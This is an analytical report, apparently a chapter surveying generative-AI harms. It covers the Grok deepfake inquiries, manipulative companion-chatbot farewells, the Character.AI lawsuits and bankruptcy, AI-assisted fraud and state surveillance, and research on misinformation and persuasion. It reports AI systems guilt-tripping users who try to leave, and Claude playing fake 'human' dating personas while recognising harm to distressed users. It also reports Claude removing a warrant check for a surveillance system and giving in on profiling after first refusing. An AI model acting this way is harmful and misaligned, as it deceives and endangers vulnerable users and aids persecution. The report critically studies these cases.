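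Vergnolle's article is an opinion piece that relies partly on accusations in lawsuits. The missing risk assessments are better evidence of neglect than of a deliberate decision to accept the harm. There are some hints about motive. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that engagement over the previous few days had been the highest in the company's history, but did not mention the images. Vergnolle also links to a report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. That suspicion is far from proof, but the company had less reason to act quickly if the images were bringing people to the site.

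### Where the inquiries stand

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations by late January 2026. Britain's, by the media regulator Ofcom, is the best documented. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives 12 January as the opening date and was still marked "open" at its last update, on 14 October. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It must first issue a provisional notice and let the company respond, and by October it had not reached that stage.

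Meanwhile, Ofcom found that accounts without proof of age could, in certain circumstances, access pornography on X. X fixed this when Ofcom raised it, and the regulator then set aside the part of its inquiry about protecting children from harmful content, without making a finding. It is now focusing on X's duties regarding illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. The narrower case may lead to a faster decision on the images that prompted it. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has opened its own investigation.

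The European Commission's inquiry was also undecided on 3 December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle asks why Europe needs a new rule when it has not finished enforcing the old one. Eleven months is not unusually long for a case against a large company that can contest every finding, but it is far longer than the nine days in which Grok posted most of the images.

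### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Their makers earn money from subscriptions and advertising, which gives them a reason to keep users talking. An app that made users feel guilty about leaving would be using one of the eight manipulative cues on Google DeepMind's list.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested whether popular companion apps manipulate users who try to leave. The researchers had a GPT model play a human user on six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After the companion had replied four times, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 responses to this goodbye from each app, 1,200 in all, and checked them by hand for manipulation. Some companions implied that leaving would hurt them. Others pressed the user with questions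 or ignored the goodbye.

More than a third of the answers used a tactic of this kind. The researchers then tested such farewells on about 3,300 American adults and found that the most effective ones increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. This increase is less alarming than it sounds, because people normally write very little after saying goodbye, so a few extra messages can multiply the total. Curiosity and irritation kept people in the conversation more than enjoyment did. The experiments used short chats with people who had no long attachment to the chatbot, so they can't show how a lonely person would react after months of daily use.

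The audit could not establish why some apps produced manipulative farewells. Language models learn from text that includes many stories in which a character begs a lover to stay, and on Character.ai users write the characters. A clinging farewell may therefore begin as an error that nobody at the company intended. It is harder to excuse once the company has seen the evidence and left the behaviour in place. One of the six apps, a wellbeing product called Flourish, produced no manipulative farewells, which shows that the behaviour is avoidable. The simplest precaution would be to instruct the model to accept a goodbye, then run the researchers' test again. Users would spend somewhat less time on the app as a result, which may be why this precaution isn't standard.

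### Character.AI and its young users

Much more serious allegations concern Character.AI, the service run by Character Technologies of California. It opened in 2022, let anyone create a chatbot with a personality, and marketed these chatbots as "AI that feels alive", according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His family sued that October, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. In 2025, a Colorado family sued over the death of their 13-year-old daughter, alleging that she had told a chatbot on the same service about her suicidal feelings and that it never directed her to get help. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy,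 citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that other families have said their children harmed themselves after using the service.

These are allegations, not court findings. A suicide usually has several causes, and we can't know what would have happened without the chatbot. Teenagers who are already in distress may also be more likely to seek out a companion chatbot, so a child confiding in one doesn't show that it caused the distress. But even without proof of causation, a company can know that it is dangerous for a chatbot to engage in sexual role-play with a 14-year-old or to carry on as usual when a child mentions suicide.

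The company also knew that it had many young users. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises a court notice from a large group of state attorneys general, who cite company records showing more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, over 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. The states say that the company marketed the product as harmless entertainment while knowing its serious safety risks. When the notice was filed, only Kentucky had sued, in January 2026. The notice also describes a case that Pennsylvania's medical board brought over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor.

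On the day the Setzer family sued, Character.AI introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later, Nolan (2025) reported that the company would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025 and introduce a new age-checking system. In the interim, it limited them to two hours of chat a day. Its chief executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, called this "a bold step forward" and hoped competitors would follow.

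The company's move was bolder than what most competitors had done, but it came 13 months after the first lawsuit. The company could have immediately restricted the two million accounts whose owners had said they were under 18. This would not have required age checks, which are difficult when people lie and can intrude on adults' privacy. Some teenagers would have opened new accounts with a false birthdate, and the company would have lost some of its most enthusiastic users, but the restriction would have protected teenagers who were honest about their age. The company could also have made every character stop the story and offer help when a user of any age mentioned suicide.

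In its defence, the company has called itself an entertainment platform, pointed to notices telling users that characters are not real people, and said that the safety of its community remained a priority. These notices correct a false belief, but a teenager can know that a character is software and still depend on it.

The states object that the ban on open-ended chat covers only users the company correctly identifies as minors, that teenagers can get round it, and that it does not extend to a feature called Stories. Because the ban is voluntary, a new owner could also drop it. The states had tried to negotiate binding terms but had not reached an agreement when the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

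### A bankruptcy with several causes

Both lawsuits and high costs contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy. In filings quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without the legal problems. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A careful company with the same costs might also have failed, so other developers can't infer much from the bankruptcy about the consequences of neglecting safety.

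The platform will probably survive the company's bankruptcy. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for Character.ai's brand, apps and AI models with an offer of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), which the company published on 2 December. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

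Adult users' accounts and chat histories will go to the buyer so that the service can continue uninterrupted. The company says it will not transfer under-18s' accounts or data, but it can keep that promise only if it knows who is under 18. The states argue that Character.AI lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025 and probably recorded many minors as adults. If so, the new owner will receive the private conversations of teenagers who gave a false age, and those teenagers will still have access to the open-ended chat that the company decided was unsuitable for them.

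## How are the models used to defraud people and to watch or silence them?

Character.AI told its users that its characters were not real people, but Anthropic reports that an app studio in China advertised more than 20 dating apps as fully human and filled them with invented singles. The studio used Claude both to build the apps and to play the singles. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Sending that many by hand would have taken roughly 280 people, each typing a message a minute for ten hours every day.

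Generative models help fraudsters a great deal, because many scams depend on weeks of friendly messages, which the models can write with little human labour. They also save labour for governments that want to read what people write and sometimes to frighten them into silence.

### From first contact to payment

OpenAI's investigators divide a scam into a "ping" that makes contact, a "zing" that stirs up emotion and a "sting" that takes the money. A network in Cambodia, which OpenAI called "Date Bait" in its February 2026 report, used AI for all three. It bought social media ads for a dating service called Klub Romantis and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to Telegram.

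There, human workers joined in, using ChatGPT to write and translate. A "mentor" pressed each man to pay to complete a series of "missions", such as supporting a chosen woman in a competition, while a feed showed AI-generated messages congratulating fake clients. The payments grew until a final demand that the scammers called the "kill". ChatGPT wrote daily reports on how much the scammers might still get from each victim. In one letter, they asked for 20.5 million rupiah to correct a made-up data error. That is roughly $1,200, although OpenAI converts it to $12,000.

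The network also used ChatGPT for office work, such as translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. At least one user asked it for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but this estimate relies on the scammers' own messages, which nobody has verified.

A second operation, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. At least six fake law firms offered to recover it. The scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, but also to draft advertisements and to produce a fake New York bar membership card and confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking help elsewhere. They promised to charge nothing until they had recovered everything, then demanded fees in advance. One of their websites imitated the FBI's Internet Crime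 Complaint Center, and anyone who clicked "file a complaint" reached a Telegram account impersonating the centre.

The Chinese dating apps made money in smaller amounts, by selling coins that users needed to keep chatting. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make live video calls and follow users on social media. Another company's model suggested replies for these workers to tap. The studio told Claude never to admit that it was automated, and used software to track users who were becoming suspicious.

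Within a single conversation, the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Claude stayed in character in practically every exchange that Anthropic sampled. That failure is understandable, because Claude could not see the false advertising or the payment system. It is harder to excuse the few exchanges in which Claude's reasoning showed that it recognised the harm, including to users who had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and it carried on anyway.

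Most scams still need people to carry them out. In August 2026, Eric Huber, who investigates criminal networks for TD Bank, demonstrated a program that drafts replies from a victim's profile and can clone voices. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) reports that Huber stressed that such tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than automate the scam. Many of the people doing this work are trafficking victims in compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar, where their captors punish them for missing quotas. Better software could reduce the demand for forced labour, or it could make each captive more profitable and the compounds larger.

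Some fraudsters use the model to do a job rather than to hold a conversation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote technology jobs under false pretences, earning money for their country's weapons programmes. They seemed unable to write basic code or a professional message without it. In another case, a criminal who had stolen data from companies and public bodies had Claude study the victims' finances to decide how much ransom to demand.

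### Familiar faces and voices

The best-known video impersonation took place in Hong Kong in early 2024. An employee of the British engineering firm Arup received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee sent the fraudsters about $25 million through ordinary bank transfers. A call to the finance chief's usual number would probably have exposed the fraud, however good the video was.

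Scammers also target families, using a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts reported losses from these "distress" scams at just over $5 million for the year. The scams may cause far more fear than that figure suggests, but they account for very little of the money Americans lose to fraud.

### How much of the loss involves AI?

People reported to the FBI $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, or about 4%. This was the first year the FBI published such a figure, so there is no earlier one to compare it with.

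| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (such as fake payment orders from a boss) | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
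| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All internet crime | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The 4% covers only what victims noticed and reported. Someone who exchanges messages with a stranger for a month usually can't tell whether software wrote them, so the true share is probably higher. The gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment fraud could exist because many victims don't realise how far AI is involved, or because most investment fraudsters don't use it. It therefore doesn't demonstrate the first explanation, although the FBI argues that it does. Some of the $893 million may have little to do with generative models, because the category covers any complaint with "AI-related information", which could include one about a swindler who merely advertised an AI trading program.

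The report also does not show that AI makes scams more lucrative. The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, twice the average for all complaints, largely because investment fraud, where losses are very large, makes up more of the AI-related complaints. Within investment fraud, the average was about $145,000 with AI and $119,000 overall. In romance scams, the average was lower with AI, at about $30,000 compared with $40,000 overall.

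The FBI's total also leaves out everyone who did not complain, and few victims do, as Claims Journal discusses in *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026). Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), based on a survey of more than 5,100 adults, suggests that 15 million Americans were victims in 2025, about 6% of adults, or some 300 people in a sample of this size. Gallup notes that more than half of the scams cost $500 or less, while the average was $5,578. A handful of very large losses must therefore strongly influence the $68 billion estimate.

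beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives the Consumer Federation of America's estimates of losses as $148.2 billion for all online scams and crimes and $6.3 billion for those enabled by AI. Both are about 7.1 times the FBI's figures, so AI's share is still 4%. The federation appears to have scaled up everything by the same factor to allow for unreported crime, in which case the $6.3 billion adds no new information about AI.

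### Surveillance with fewer staff

In Mali, one independent consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system, Lakana 360, covers all three national mobile operators and roughly 25 million SIM cards, about one for each person in the country. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards. An official can enter any phone number and receive a written dossier on its owner. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had Claude remove the warrant check from the part that writes the dossiers.

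Claude wrote the software but did not read the intercepted messages or write any dossiers. A different model, running on the service's own computers, does the analysis, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant ended the engineering help without stopping the surveillance. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented how Mali's security services detain and abduct journalists and opposition figures, so a dossier there can have serious consequences.

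The clearest case of software replacing analysts comes from a Chinese intelligence unit that watches religious groups. Anthropic says the unit once had many teams and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Anthropic doesn't give staff numbers, so it is unclear how much labor this saved. The office's targets included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan exiles and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The office used Claude to turn sources in several languages into standard files, each with a section on scandals and other material that officials could use against the person.

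Two Iranian units linked to the country's paramilitary and security agencies used Claude mainly for programming. One, based in Qom, built a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool and secretly collected the identities of social media users. The other had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Both units fed data into a central system in which a person's file listed their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action". Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but wrote much of the software for doing so. A request for a browser extension or a database screen can look harmless when the user doesn't explain its purpose.

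Surveillance can also lead to deception much like a romance scam. An operator probably working for Chinese state security used Claude to search messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups for people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur fighters. The operator favoured people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned, and noted who still had relatives in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese state could pressure. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote the approaches in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It also played an expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. Claude declined some of the worst requests, including help with covert interrogation.

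### Silencing critics

The Chinese police call their campaign against critics at home and abroad "cyber special operations". It included a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, which ChatGPT refused to help a user plan. The plan called for sending Japanese politicians fake email complaints from supposed foreign residents. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) mentions only the refusal, but ChatGPT also edited the user's status reports on many other operations.

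Those reports mention more than 100 tactics. Operators flooded critics with abuse, filed thousands of false complaints to get the critics' accounts suspended and tried to damage their mental health. They spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, then photographed the posters and circulated the pictures as if they were the work of local people. The user also described operators who posed as American immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law.

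Some of the user's claims match public evidence. Voice of America's Chinese service reported the false news of Jie's death in 2023. The critic Hui Bo's X account was restricted when OpenAI checked it, and several impostors used the same name and picture. Other claims, such as the one about immigration officials, rest on the user's word alone. The user had reason to exaggerate in reports to superiors, but also recorded some poor results. Of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments.

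View counts are a poor measure of harassment, however, because a threatening message can intimidate its target even if no one else reads it. The user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up altogether, and OpenAI takes the claim seriously even though it couldn't confirm it.

Generative AI played a modest part here. The gravestone hoax dates from August 2023, and the material that OpenAI found online did not appear to come from its models. The user reported 300 operators in one province alone. They were experimenting with AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, but still had to travel to people's homes for some of the work.

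### What happens when watching is cheap

Governments have always needed staff to read people's messages and write files on them, which limits how many people they can watch. An agency therefore starts with the people who worry it most and stops when its analysts run out of time. The Iranian organisation that analysed the tweets claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year, or about one Iranian in 14,000. A teacher who complained about the government to friends was fairly safe, because no analyst had a day free to investigate her.

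Suppose a file costs $100 of an analyst's time and software reduces that to $1. The same budget now pays for a hundred times as many files. There are not a hundred times as many prominent dissidents, so the agency will start files on their friends, then on people who once signed a petition, and eventually on the teacher.

In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that AI has so far made surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. Most of the cases support this. The Chinese and Iranian operators mainly watched the dissidents, exiles and minorities that their governments have watched for decades.

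A government whose enemies haven't changed can still watch many more of their supporters. The religious-affairs office compiled a profile of a college instructor as well as files on cardinals. Claude initially refused but then helped a Chinese police academy student name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean close monitoring or a coercive summons. The student's list doesn't prove that AI led police to target more people, because China's police were intercepting people with grievances long before they had chatbots. Mali's system is stronger evidence, since its designer made it able to produce a dossier on anyone with a phone, though nobody outside the service knows how many it has produced.

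Arrests and interrogations still take officers, so AI surveillance will probably lead to files on many more people than are imprisoned. A file can harm someone who is never arrested. The Iranian units vetted candidates for official positions, and someone who has no idea what is in their file can't correct it. Even if software wrongly flagged only 1% of Mali's SIM cards as suspicious, that would be 250,000 cards, and an agency that had used AI to employ fewer analysts would have few people to check them.

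A large surveillance office employs many people who might refuse an order or talk to a journalist, but one consultant with a Claude subscription did the programming for Lakana 360.

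## Has generative AI made the public worse informed or easier to mislead?

Fraud and surveillance can harm many people without making the public worse informed, so effects on the whole population need separate evidence. Nothing so far shows that generative AI has made the public worse informed, but the evidence is too thin to rule this out. Some of the reasons researchers gave in 2023 for expecting little harm have also since weakened.

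### The case against a large effect

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that fears about generative AI were overblown, mainly because demand, more than supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. Falsehoods were plentiful and free long before ChatGPT, yet the average internet user read very few of them. A small, vocal group, mostly strong partisans and people who distrust institutions, did most of the reading. Anyone who wants a story about a stolen election can already find one, and because attention is finite, a million more such stories would mainly compete for the same readers.

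Simon and colleagues made similar arguments about quality and personalisation. Forgers have had Photoshop for decades, and most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, where they would never see a better forgery. Tailored political messages had shown small effects at best, and generative AI does not make it cheaper to deliver them. Reliable news organisations can use AI too. Since people read far more reliable news than misinformation, they say AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for its net effect to favour misinformation.

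That threshold is reassuring only if each extra true story cancels out an extra false one, and an accurate report on the budget doesn't help a voter who has the wrong date for the election. The share of false stories can also rise even when AI adds more reliable stories than false ones. Suppose someone reads 99 reliable stories and one false one, and AI increases their reading of reliable stories by 1% and of false ones by 10%. They now read about one more reliable story and 0.1 more false ones, but the false share has risen from 1% to about 1.09%.

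The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked the sceptical view against the 2024 elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reviewed every case that Wired magazine's election project had collected worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

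For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI would cost at most a few hundred dollars. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports, for example, that the magician who made the fake Biden call said the audio cost $1 and took 20 minutes. A human impersonator would have charged much more, but someone paying for thousands of phone calls could have afforded one.

Crude fakes were also more common. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the 2024 US election, found "cheap fakes" (clips slowed down, cut or taken out of context with ordinary tools) seven times as often as AI-made content. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition candidate Rahul Gandhi so that he seemed to predict his rival's victory. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a successful fake mostly pleases people who already agree with it, which a crude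 one can do.

Their sample includes only fakes that somebody noticed, so it may miss the most convincing ones. It also doesn't measure how many people saw the fakes. But Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) used a different database in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* and also found that only a fraction of political deepfakes were deceptive.

### Which premises have held up

The evidence so far best supports the argument about distribution. Most of the influence operations in the company reports reached few people, and the AI ads identified in the 2026 midterms accounted for less than 3% of political ad spending. In Velez and colleagues' field experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed anyone's opinion.

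The argument about cost has become weaker. A few hundred dollars buys one fake recording, but not the millions of messages that the Chinese dating studio's personas sent. AI saves the most money when a deception requires replies to its targets. In 2023, Simon and colleagues set aside the idea that chatbots might form relationships with many people and then feed them misinformation, calling it "entirely speculative". The dating studio has since shown that forming such relationships is possible on a large scale, and the MEK network used an AI-assisted impersonation to hold political conversations with an activist's contacts.

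They also set aside chatbots' accidental errors because they saw no clear way for such errors to spread. That was more reasonable when fewer people asked chatbots about the news. A popular chatbot can repeat an error to everyone who asks, so the error doesn't have to spread from person to person.

### Manufactured crowds

The main argument on the other side is about groups of AI agents, programs that can carry out many steps without a person directing each one. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal in varied language, adapt to people's reactions, operate across platforms and need little human oversight. One person could run thousands of these agents.

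Such a swarm could mislead people without stating anything false. People judge which opinions are normal partly by what others seem to think. A parent who sees forty members of a local group complain about a school may treat the complaints as forty separate observations. If one operator wrote all forty posts, the parent has learned only what that operator wants people to believe. Varying the wording and posting times would also help the accounts evade detectors that look for copied text and synchronised activity. An operator could use the same method to target a journalist with a mass of abuse that looks spontaneous.

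This partly answers the sceptics, because a swarm can join communities that people already read for other reasons, so it doesn't need an audience that wants misinformation. However, its accounts still have to avoid being removed from the platform and get people's attention. The Malaysian election platform's fake accounts reached only Category Two on the Breakout Scale.

In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The *Science* article discusses this operation and suggests that AI could overcome the limits of a human workforce. But the audience was probably this concentrated because of how the posts were distributed as well as limited labour, so cheaper posts alone would not have solved the problem.

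Schroeder also led a later study, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), which found no clear evidence by October that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. The team expects mixed operations to come first, with people providing local knowledge and credibility and models providing translation and volume. The study cites one state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, with no detectable loss of credibility in a survey experiment. These findings don't show that more people read the articles.

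The study also covers a gap in the work of Simon and colleagues, who acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was the most widely used news source in 38 African countries surveyed, so a swarm would reach few people directly. But those few include many journalists, officials and religious leaders, and if they repeated a planted story on the radio, an online correction might never reach the listeners. This is plausible in countries such as Mali and Ethiopia, but nobody has yet measured it.

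### Software between people and the news

AI products can also influence what people learn even when no one is secretly using them for propaganda, since chatbots sometimes repeat false claims, as NewsGuard's audits found. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which users kept insisting on something false, such as that a square has five sides. Seven models affirmed the falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, and some switched back and forth between affirming and rejecting it. Someone who wants a false belief confirmed may eventually get that from the weaker models, but the range suggests that developers can largely prevent this.

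Tools that rewrite people's posts could have a subtler effect by changing the opinions those posts express. For *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on contested subjects while preserving the writer's meaning. The models shifted the opinions anyway. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made the posts it improved more favourable to every subject tested except atheism.

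The team then modelled how small shifts could build up in a social network. Each person has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). At each step, the AI pulls the opinions that people appear to hold towards a fixed point of its own. Each person then combines their contacts' apparent opinions with their own original opinion.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, the AI's point is 0.8, and it moves each post a tenth of the way there. A single edit turns 0.5 into 0.53. If people give their original opinion a weight of 20% and their contacts 80%, opinion settles at the value of *x* that satisfies this equation:

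*x* = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9*x* + 0.1 × 0.8)

The answer is about 0.59, a shift nearly three times as large as the single edit. If people instead give half the weight to their original opinion, the group settles at about 0.53, with no amplification. The result depends heavily on how stubborn people are, which is hard to measure. The example also assumes that every post passes through the AI, and LinkedIn has withdrawn its post-improvement tool.

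Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested Grok's "Explain this post" feature on X. Grok was more likely to add supporting context to pro-life posts than to pro-choice posts, and the team traced this to one guideline in Grok's instructions. The audit shows how a small design choice can tilt the information many people receive, but it did not measure whether users changed their minds.

### Calling real evidence fake

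Convincing fakes may also help people deny things they really did. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend". *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to war-crimes trials, where a commander recorded giving an unlawful order could say someone had cloned the voice. This claim could help even if the judges eventually rejected it, presumably because prosecutors would have to spend time and money proving the recording was genuine.

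*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether such denials work for politicians. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals. Some then saw the politician falsely dismiss the story as fake, either by stressing how hard it is to know what is true or by blaming opponents.

When the scandal appeared in text, the first response raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. In one experiment, about 44% of people who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a denial. When the scandal appeared on video, only one of four tests found a benefit for the politician. The false denials did not reduce trust in the media, but only 23% to 33% of the comparison groups trusted the media to begin with.

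These results support the sceptics more than the name "liar's dividend" suggests. The benefit appeared mainly for written reports, which politicians could deny long before deepfakes existed. Calling a story fake worked better than apologising or staying silent, but the researchers describe it only as "at least as effective" as a simple denial. Simon and colleagues likewise argue that the tactic doesn't depend on the technology, and note that Donald Trump had questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape by 2017.

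However, the video experiments took place in February 2021 and November 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available. Between the two, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. Many voters have now seen realistic AI versions of candidates in campaign ads, so they may be more likely than those participants to believe that a genuine video is fake.

Even so, political loyalty may affect what people believe more than technical doubt does. In March 2024, a news presenter posted a fake recording and accused Sudan's army chief of orchestrating an attack on civilians. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that only 10.3% of the comments raised the possibility that it was made with AI. People generally distrusted the recording, but mostly because it conflicted with their politics, and the same reasoning would lead them to reject a genuine one.

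### AI that corrects false beliefs

Chatbots can also make people better informed. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Science* later issued an expression of concern about inconsistencies in how the researchers had screened participants. Both main results hold in the team's corrected data, which were released in September 2026 and cover 2,044 believers.

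In November, the same researchers published new experiments. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports that a conversation with GPT-5.2 reduced belief in the theory by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.4 points for a conversation about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. About 23% of those who had leaned towards believing it ended up leaning against it.

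Facts seem to account for most of the effect. In a separate experiment with GPT-4, the usual conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points, but by only 3.8 when the AI avoided evidence and reasoned argument. With GPT-5.2, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, which suggests that a well-informed person might do nearly as well.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found that conversations with AI also reduced belief in election fraud among 1,802 Republicans who had endorsed such claims about the 2020 election. The strongest believers changed their views the most. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can counter conspiracy theories that are still emerging. Many of these studies share authors, so replications by unconnected teams would be especially valuable.

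The same ability can be used to spread false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Participants trusted AI more after either kind of conversation, and the increase was slightly larger among those it had misled.

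This weakens the sceptics' claim about demand, because the participants had not been committed believers looking for support. But when the AI corrected its false claims immediately afterwards, belief fell below where it had started. Telling the ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate information also reduced how much it could raise belief in conspiracies, to 4.6 points, while it could still lower belief by 11 points.

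What people then tell others may matter more for the public as a whole. In the final experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after talking to one of four newer models. After a debunking conversation, the share willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Conversations promoting the theory changed what people would post much less. If real posts follow the same pattern, corrections would spread further than falsehoods, even though both change minds equally well.

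Both kinds of chatbot can only influence people who talk to them, and a committed believer has little reason to look for one that debunks their beliefs. People are more likely to get both true and false information from the ordinary assistants they already use, so the net effect will depend heavily on how accurate those assistants are. The 43 online safety experts in Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues' *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) expected attackers to gain the advantage first and defenders to catch up later, but this is only a forecast.

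### What would settle the dispute

Counts of deepfakes, ads and articles measure supply. To find out whether the public is worse informed, researchers would have to record what a representative group of people see and test what they know over several years. Four observations would help to decide between the two sides:

| Observation | Result that would favour the sceptics | Result that would favour their opponents |
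|---|---|---|
| Exposure to false AI-made content in a representative sample | It stays within a small group as supply grows | It spreads to people who were not looking for it |
| Opinions after a platform removes coordinated AI accounts from half of its communities, chosen at random | Both halves hold similar opinions | The two halves come to differ in what they think others believe, and then in their own views |
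| Support for politicians who call a genuine video fake | No higher than after a simple denial | Higher, especially among people who have seen many AI videos |
| Knowledge of current events after months of free chatbot access for a random group | Scores stay the same or improve | Scores fall, or users share the chatbot's errors |

Testing politicians' denials would be easiest, since it needs only an updated version of Schiff and colleagues' survey. The test with coordinated accounts would provide the most evidence about swarms, but only a platform could run it. As the *Science* article points out, platforms have a financial reason not to investigate fake accounts too closely, because these accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

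## What can companies do to prevent misuse, and how well does it work?

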